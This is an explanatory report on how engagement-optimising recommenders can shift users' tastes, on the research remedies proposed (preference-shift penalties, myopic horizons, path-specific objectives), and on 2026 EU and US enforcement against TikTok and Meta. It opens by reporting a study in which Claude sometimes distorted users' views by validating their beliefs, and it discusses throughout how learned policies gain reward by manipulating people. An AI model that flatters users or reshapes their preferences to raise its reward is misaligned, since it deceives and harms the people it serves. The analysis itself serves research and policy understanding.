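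*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In serious cases, Claude most often did this by validating what the user already believed. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than usual, so training on those ratings would encourage more of them. Most users who had visibly adopted a distorted belief kept it and expressed no regret, so a later survey might not have revealed the problem either.

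### Why tampering is hard to see in a real feed

There is still no good public evidence that any deployed feed tampers with its users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. The experiment on X comes close, because turning on the algorithm changed which accounts people followed and shifted their opinions. But it did not show that the algorithm chose posts because this preference shift would increase engagement. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender learned from later rewards as well as immediate ones, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the recommender's live tests measured changes in what people saw and watched, and did not isolate any effect on their preferences.

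Viewing records alone can't show whether the feed changed a user's tastes. If a user watches far more true crime in June than in January, the feed may have created the taste or discovered one she already had, or a friend may have recommended a series.

The sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform shows how easy it is to confuse these explanations. Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting change in people's viewing mainly to what the recommender had learned about them, but it could be mistaken for a change in their tastes.

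Company insiders have more data but face some of the same difficulties. Average results could hide a policy that changes only a small group of users, as the sycophancy tests did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. A ranker may also have come to influence users through years of A/B tests, and inspecting its reward formula would not reveal that.

To investigate whether a policy changes users' tastes, a platform could randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a myopic policy for several months, then show everyone randomly chosen items for a week. If the two groups responded differently to the same items, the policies had probably left them with different tastes. If the long-horizon group also clicked more, its tastes had become easier to satisfy, as the tampering explanation predicts. The comparison would have to account for people who stopped using the app, because a policy that drove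 away hard-to-please users would otherwise appear to have changed the people who stayed.

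## Ways to restrain a recommender's influence on preferences

A trial on real users can show that a policy changes people's tastes, but only after it has changed them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting the change before release and penalising the policy for it. Other researchers propose shortening the policy's horizon, not rewarding it for changes in the user, or choosing recommendations that keep the user's tastes steady. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from theory and simulated users.

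### Forecasting a shift from old logs

A platform's logs record what people saw and chose, but not what they wanted. To estimate preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a formula like those simulators use to turn scores into click probabilities. They train a network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history. The choice model uses this estimate to predict her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the logs. Because the network makes a new estimate after every choice, it also learns how preferences tend to change with what people see.

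To forecast the effect of a new policy, a program starts from a real user's history and lets the policy pick a slate of items. The network estimates her preferences, the program draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, and the slate and choice are added to her history. Repeating this many times gives a range of preferences she might end up with. If an earlier policy has changed her preferences, a second network can estimate the original ones from her later choices.

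Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the network's estimates were almost as good as those of a program given the exact rules for how the users' preferences changed. This held even when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong. Real logs would be harder to learn from, because an interest that people already had may look like one that the videos created. Logs from many different policies would help, because similar people would then have seen different videos.

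### Penalising the gap

The next step is to compare the forecast with a change that the designers consider safe. Carroll and colleagues represent preferences and items as lists of numbers, and multiply them to get an item's value to the user, as RecSim does. If $x_t^\pi$ is the item she picks under policy $\pi$, $u_t^\pi$ her preferences at that time and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences she would have had after a safe change, the distance is

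$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

This distance is how much more the policy's recommendations are worth to a user with her actual preferences than they would be with the safe ones. The user from the previous section has a 30% chance of clicking on true crime at first, which rises to 70% as she watches it. Thirty true-crime videos get 19.2 clicks from her on average, but would have got 9 with her original tastes, so the distance is 10.2. Thirty documentaries get 12 clicks and don't change her tastes, so their distance is 0. If the designers multiply the distance by a weight and subtract the result from the clicks, the policy switches to documentaries once the weight exceeds about 0.71.

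Carroll and colleagues use two safe baselines, the user's initial preferences and her "natural" preferences, which she would have developed if the app had shown her random items. With the weights they chose, penalising distance from both baselines amounts to maximising the sum of the recommendations' values to the user under her current, initial and natural preferences.

The test used simulated users whose preferences are represented as directions on a circle. Their preferences start near 130°, but their choices are most predictable when their preferences are near 270°, so a recommender can earn more engagement by shifting them there.

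| Policy | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Judged by the sum, the long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised policy was trained to maximise this sum, so its high score is unsurprising. The first row is more informative, because it shows that the long-horizon policy earned the most engagement by recommending things that would have had slightly negative value to people at the start.

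With the penalty, engagement was 30% lower than under the unpenalised long-horizon policy and about 8% lower than under the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call the 30% loss a "slight expense", but Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as significant.

The figures in the table use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real platform wouldn't know. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised policy still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the network badly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised policy, estimating the distance between users' actual and natural preferences at 3.5 when it was about 8.6, probably because few users in the logs had moved so far. A penalty based on such estimates would be weakest for the policies that most need it. In this test, though, a policy trained entirely on simulated responses still achieved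 a true score of 15.52.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

The method depends on the choice of baseline, and both initial preferences and a random feed are open to objection. Using initial preferences makes every change suspect, including a beginner's growing love of the guitar. A random feed allows for change, but it also influences people. In the simulation, the preferences of users shown random recommendations also drifted, in the opposite direction from those of users under the long-horizon policy.

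A random feed can itself cause the shift that the penalty is meant to prevent. If half the catalogue is true crime, random recommendations will raise the user's interest in it about half as fast as the long-horizon policy does, but her click rate will reach 70% after about sixteen recommendations on average. With the tastes she would develop that way, she would click on about 17.4 of the thirty true-crime videos. The distance shrinks from 10.2 to 1.8, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy. What counts as natural therefore depends on what creators upload, which depends on what the platform has been promoting.

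Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that random recommendations are a crude stand-in for their ideal baseline, a user who could look through everything herself without a platform choosing for her. They also reply that the method is deliberately conservative. It starts from a few preference changes that designers have reason to trust and flags anything very different, even though some of what it flags will be harmless.

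This is a good answer to the complaint that the penalty would block welcome changes, since a platform can investigate a false alarm. It doesn't help when the baseline itself includes the harmful change, because the method then raises no alarm. Using both baselines reduces this risk, since the distance from the user's initial preferences would still be 10.2.

### Planning less far ahead

A simpler remedy is to make the policy short-sighted. A policy that counts only the next four clicks will stay with documentaries, because true crime brings more clicks in total only from the sixth video. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simple model in which a policy can change a user's preferences once and permanently. If the changed user would bring a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever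 could, a sufficiently long horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

A myopic policy, which has a short horizon, gains nothing by giving up clicks now to make users' tastes easier to satisfy later, but it can still change those tastes by accident. If the user had started with a 45% chance of clicking on true crime, a myopic policy would have shown it every time, and her click rate would have climbed to 70%. The myopic policy in the 2022 simulation also pushed users towards the same region as the long-horizon policy, though less strongly.

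Myopia can also make some harms worse. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a myopic policy keeps recommending it, while a policy with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

Keeping a system myopic is difficult because selection among several learners can bring back the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward to change one group of users, it moves to another group before the benefit arrives. Context swapping worked in their simplest tests but not in their simulated news feed.

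In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tested context swapping in the same news feed and found a likely explanation. Swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Eventually it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted more than they would have without swapping. Users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender that keeps correctly predicting their favourite topic strengthens that preference, whatever its incentives.

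### Leaving changed tastes out of the reward

Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the long horizon. In the causal diagram from the previous section, a recommendation can affect the reward directly or by changing the user's hidden preferences. A path-specific objective counts the direct effect and ignores the one that passes through her preferences. In simplified form, the policy maximises

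$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, \bar{z}_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the recommendation, $\bar{z}_t$ is the preferences she would have had after some default recommendation, and $s_t$ is everything else about her situation. The default could be a random item, or the designers could simply hold her preferences at their current value.

If the policy plans with the user's click rates held at 30% for true crime and 40% for documentaries, it shows her documentaries however far ahead it plans. If a friend then gets her interested in true crime and her click rate for it rises to 50%, the policy switches to true crime, because it uses her current tastes at each decision. A policy that always used her original tastes would keep showing documentaries.

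The same flexibility lets a policy benefit from changes it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that earns 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short route, before it melts, and 1 for taking a long route. A person is blocking the short route. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river. A learner with a path-specific objective takes the long route, but if one of its random exploratory moves knocks the person in, it then uses the short one. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible adaptation, and it may be in this example. But in a feed, three exploratory true-crime videos would raise the user's click rate from 30% to 45%, and the policy would then show her nothing else.

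In the simulated news feed, the researchers removed the reward for changing users' interests but still let the recommenders gain from users' loyalty, which good service can earn. Across 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell. Training took less than 15% longer. But the drift didn't stop, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

The remedy is therefore safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut when handled at random. People's political beliefs might be stable, because most people hear many points of view. But if the posts that most interest someone also radicalise them, a policy with no incentive to radicalise them will still do so.

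The objective is also hard to compute for real people. It requires knowing how a user would respond if a recommendation had affected everything except her preferences, and no experiment can reveal this beyond a single step, so developers would have to rely on a simulator or strong assumptions. They would also have to decide which parts of a person the policy mustn't exploit, which is a moral question as well as a technical one.

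### Holding preferences steady

Removing the incentive to change people is different from rewarding a policy for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the former, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, explore the latter. They represent a user's preferences $p_t$ and each item $q_t$ as arrows of length 1, and assume that every recommendation moves her preferences according to

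$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

The arrow is then rescaled to length 1. The term in brackets is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it, so her preferences move towards items she likes and away from those she dislikes. The number $\eta_t$ sets how impressionable she is.

In this model, the recommender can easily maximise a user's enjoyment by picking any item she likes even slightly and repeating it until it becomes her favourite. Dean and Morgenstern warn that users with different tastes could then converge on the same few items, an outcome they call mode collapse.

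One proposal is to reward the policy for $p_t^\top p_0$, which measures how close the user's preferences stay to where they began. Always showing the item nearest to her initial preferences still shifts them. If that item points 30° away from them and $\eta_t$ is always 0.5, the first showing moves her preferences 9° towards it, and five showings move them 26° in total.

A random mixture works better. If the catalogue has one item 30° to her left and another 30° to her right, showing each half the time makes the pulls cancel on average. Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate suitable probabilities for larger catalogues. They prove that her preferences will very probably settle where they started if the catalogue has enough variety around her tastes and each recommendation affects her less than the one before. If the effect doesn't shrink, her preferences never settle.

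The method also requires knowing the user's initial preferences, and each item shown to learn them changes them a little. Dean and Morgenstern show that the user's reactions to a varied enough set of items can in principle reveal those initial preferences, but they leave an algorithm for noisy reactions to future work. They didn't test the method on real people.

Keeping preferences steady is a questionable goal even where the method works. If a user became interested in politics through her friends, the reward would fall, and a capable policy could raise it again by steering her back to her earlier interests. The 2024 paper describes a similar danger, "reward lock-in", in systems that evaluate all outcomes by a person's initial preferences. If a user believes in conspiracy theories when training starts and later loses interest, the best policy by this standard is to revive his interest in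 them.

### Changes that users would welcome

None of these remedies takes into account whether the user wanted to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that this makes them all unsatisfactory. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a film or wanting to like mushrooms. Two people might acquire the same taste from the same feed, and one might be glad while the other regrets it. A causal analysis could show that the feed changed both of them, but not that it wronged only the person who regrets the change.

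The 2024 paper supports them on this point. In its main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points of reward when it first shows him conspiracy content, because he dislikes it, but gains 100 each time after he has changed. Real-time rewards therefore favour converting him over any horizon longer than two steps. As with the guitar lessons, the same numbers could fit a welcome change, and the mathematics alone can't show whether the change is welcome.

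The paper compares eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use. If a policy is judged only by the user's final preferences, it can manipulate her freely, because her earlier preferences don't count. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as having no system according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing meets this condition.

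Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they prefer. If a recommender could predict how an item would change users, it could warn them first, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they could say whether a run of 1970s musicals reflected a real interest or a passing whim. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might respond by changing the meta-preferences themselves, which would make later changes in preferences look legitimate. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how hard it would be for a recommender to shift them. Warnings would also depend on the uncertain forecasts described above, and people who ignore satisfaction surveys might ignore warnings too.

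The argument is right about remedies that try to separate good influence from bad, but it doesn't apply equally to all remedies. A path-specific objective can remove the reward for changing someone without anyone having to judge whether the change is good. But it also removes the reward for helping a beginner through the dull guitar lessons. A platform therefore needs to know what users want to become if it intends to guide them there, but not if it only wants to stop rewarding the policy for changing them.

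### Tests on real data

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these remedies on real users, but some recent work measures related changes. *MEMOIR* (2026) tracks how Amazon reviewers' behaviour changes over time, for example in the kinds of product they review, and finds that such change is common. The tracking is meant to improve predictions of their behaviour, and it doesn't establish whether recommendations caused the change. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) compares the share of videos on a user's topic of interest among recommended videos with the share among random videos. This measures drift in the feed, which may not change the viewer's preferences.

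Other studies still rely on models of users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 language-model users only action and horror films. After about 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate films in those genres higher. Such users could help test remedies, but the paper calls for further validation. A language model may behave this way because its training text describes people doing so.

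Users might also protect themselves by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to limit how far their opinions drift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) model this behaviour. Such users consume less, but the first paper identifies conditions in which they still end up better off than people who accept everything. They can do this without the platform's cooperation, but they have to notice that they are drifting and resist items chosen to appeal to them.

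The forecasts in the 2022 paper would be the easiest of these proposals to test. A platform could use earlier logs to predict how each of two policies already in use would change users' tastes, then run the trial proposed at the end of the previous section on both. If the predictions were wrong for those policies, there would be little reason to trust them for a new one.

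## How courts and regulators treat engagement-driven design

A platform that earns money from engagement has little reason to adopt such remedies on its own. In 2026, courts and regulators in Europe and the United States pressed several of the largest platforms to change, though most of the changes they sought were to parts of the app other than the recommender.

A regulator could object to a platform's content, its interface or its recommender, and each objection calls for a different change. Suppose a teenager watches weight-loss videos until two in the morning. The content is the videos, and the interface includes the notification that brought her back to the app and the autoplay that starts each video. The recommender chose those videos because its training led it to predict that she would watch them.

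### European charges over addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services, including their recommenders, create for society and to take effective steps against those risks. The European Commission enforces these duties. It first issues preliminary findings, which resemble a formal charge, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes any decision.

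In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender made the app addictive. It said that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them on "autopilot". It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. The first two requests concern the interface and are fairly specific, but adapting the recommender could involve many different changes.

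TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if its 2025 turnover reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for.

In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook as well. That month it also issued findings on how TikTok treats minors' accounts, and asked TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users in its main feed. This would limit which videos the recommender can choose from but would not change its objective.

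### The "rabbit hole" finding

On 6 November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of harming users through its recommender system. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials said they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind by any regulator. They distinguished the case from those about notifications and endless scrolling, and said it was not about removing content. They said they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips.

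According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The system treats watching or liking a video about weight loss or sadness as a sign of interest, even when the viewer is unwell. The Commission objects to the repetition of hundreds of similar videos that are individually harmless. The earlier studies that found few rabbit holes on YouTube don't address this complaint, because they looked for a path towards extreme videos. The complaint also doesn't depend on user tampering, since a myopic recommender that only predicts what people will watch would behave the same way.

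The Commission also says that tapping "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over people's stated wishes. Suppose, for simplicity, that each weight-loss video a user finishes adds 1 point to the score of similar videos, and each tap on "not interested" subtracts 10. After fifty finished videos and two taps, the score is still 30. A third tap lowers it to 20, but ten more finished videos bring it back to 30.

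The full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), says TikTok should, for example, rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, and said it gave users direct control over what they see.

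The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used TikTok's internal documents and data. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which is plausible because anyone can measure repetition from the recommendations alone. But officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often the problem occurs.

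*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledged that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm wellbeing. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos, but it doesn't say how much repetition they allow. It rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removed, although dispersion applies to videos that break no rules. TikTok reports how many people used the controls it offers, but not whether their feeds changed.

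TikTok could have produced better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group's feeds with everyone else's would show whether the changes worked. But withholding the changes would leave some vulnerable people unprotected, so such a trial should be short and exclude users known to be at risk.

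All the findings against TikTok are still preliminary. A fine could come in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

### Two European proposals

The Commission has also proposed two new laws, which the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

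The EU's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would prohibit social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors. The designs it names include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards that users lose if they don't return regularly (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a supervised account, limited to one hour a day. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, explains that the proposal almost exclusively regulates design rather than content, which lets the EU rely on its powers over the single market and avoid a field traditionally left to member states.

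Reports differ on what the KIDS Act would do to recommenders. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that recommenders would have to drop implicit engagement signals for minors, while Martin writes that platforms could no longer rely solely on engagement signals. The difference matters because a platform that scored videos by watch time plus a hundredth of a survey answer would no longer rely solely on engagement, but its feed would hardly change.

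The Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November, would protect adults too. It would let people turn off addictive features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of the Act's new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. An off switch changes the interface only for people who use it. The time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested were popular, but the researchers had guided people through setting them.

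### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have dealt with engagement-driven design mainly in lawsuits for damages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and the companies appealed in July.

The plaintiff's lawyers focused on the apps' design, including their endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects platforms from most liability for what other people post. The verdict awards money to one person and doesn't order either company to redesign anything. It matters mainly as a test case for the many similar lawsuits still pending.

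Critics say the verdict rests on disputed science. The experiments described earlier partly support them, because reducing adults' use improved their wellbeing only slightly and none of the experiments isolated the effect of endless feeds or autoplay. Plaintiffs answer that a court has to decide whether a product harmed a particular person, and that the average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. If heavy use lowered the wellbeing of 5% of teenagers by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in some of those experiments.

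This answer is sound, but it also limits what the verdict can establish. A plaintiff may have been harmed even if the average effect is small, but her winning doesn't show that the harm is common. A jury must also decide what would have happened to her without the app, which is much harder than comparing two randomly assigned groups. The Commission has an easier task under the DSA, because it only has to show that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk.

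### Product defects or editorial choices

The other main objection concerns free speech. Critics argue that choosing what to show people, in what order and for how long is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of front page, and that treating it as a product defect is a way around the protections for publishers. They also argue that a claim about infinite scroll is really a claim about the videos, because the interface can't do the harm by itself if the videos are too dull to keep people awake.

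Plaintiffs reply that autoplay and late-night notifications express no opinion and work the same way whatever the videos are about. A company could switch them off without removing any posts. Plaintiffs also argue that a platform required to warn users about a risk can still publish what it likes.

The plaintiffs have the better argument about the interface, because a court can examine its design even if content also contributes to the harm. Ranking is a harder question because, in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour.

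The reward may therefore affect how much legal protection a feed gets. A policy trained purely on watch time does not reflect a judgement about which videos deserve attention, so its choices are difficult to describe as the company's opinion. When Kuaishou lowered the reward for videos from content farms, it made a judgement about quality that looks much more editorial. A platform that replaced engagement with a societal objective might gain legal protection against regulators. Most large feeds combine predicted behaviour with the company's own rules, so courts will probably have to examine them one at a time.

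### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The states had accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children and concealing the danger. The payment equals about a month of Meta's revenue, based on the 2025 total of $201 billion reported by Ortutay (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports a sum of up to $17.1 billion, and Parsons (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, counts 52 attorneys general, including those of US territories.

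Under the proposed settlement, children would face a "hard cap" on daily time and pauses during use on Instagram and Facebook. Meta would stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays, check ages more reliably, strengthen parental controls, limit the display of "like" counts and add controls on content about eating disorders, self-harm and bullying. Most of the announced terms concern the interface and access to it, and none changes what the ranking maximises. The reforms depend on similar action by TikTok and YouTube, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). This condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to its rivals, but it could delay the changes.

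An earlier ruling may help explain why the terms avoid ranking. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who presided over the Oakland trial, held in related lawsuits that Section 230 barred claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but she allowed others, such as claims over weak parental controls.

A cap can still help. In the two-selves model, the user with a moreishness of 0.8 watched six videos and got nothing out of the session overall. If the app stopped her after three, she would watch about 2.7 on average, and the session would be worth about 2.6 to her. But the platform would then have no reason to restrain itself. Raising moreishness above 0.8 made her quit the app when there was no cap, but with a cap the platform could raise it to 1, so that she always watched all three videos. The session would then be worth 2.25 to her, which is still more than she got without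 the cap.

### Which measures would reach the reward

| Measure | Status | Change to the interface | Change to the recommender | New training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February finding | Preliminary | Less infinite scroll, screen-time breaks | Unspecified "adapting" | Unclear |
| TikTok, November finding | Preliminary | Controls easier to find and use | No use of viewing time, more use of explicit preferences | Possibly |
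| Los Angeles verdict | Under appeal | None ordered | None ordered | No |
| Meta's settlement | Proposed when announced | Time caps, pauses, fewer notifications | None announced | No |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | No endless feeds without breaks for minors | Limits on engagement signals for minors | Possibly, for minors |
| California, under-16s | Enacted | No autoplay | No personalised feed | Not necessarily |

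California's ban, reported in Stanciuc's *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (2026), removes personalised ranking instead of giving it a better goal. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will similarly stop platforms from using minors' personal data to recommend content to them, according to MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026). A feed that ranked posts by overall popularity might comply with both laws and still favour whatever people find hardest to stop watching. In August 2026 Meta asked a court to block an earlier California law that requires parents' consent for algorithmic recommendations to under-18s, saying it would otherwise have to "fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026).

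The November finding comes closest to changing the reward, but its effect depends on what "indicator" means. If TikTok only had to stop using a person's viewing time as information about her, it could infer her tastes from her likes and still train the recommender to maximise viewing time. If it also had to remove viewing time from the reward, it would need to train on something else. Training on likes alone would not solve the problem the Commission describes, because a teenager who likes weight-loss videos would still be shown more of them.

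Explicit preferences would be a better basis for recommendations to the few people who state them, but someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting. Limits on repetition would protect her even when she had asked for those videos.

A rule about the reward would also have to cover the A/B tests TikTok uses to choose which version to launch, because that choice can bring back incentives that the reward leaves out. A regulator could ask for both the reward formula and the metrics used to decide recent launches.
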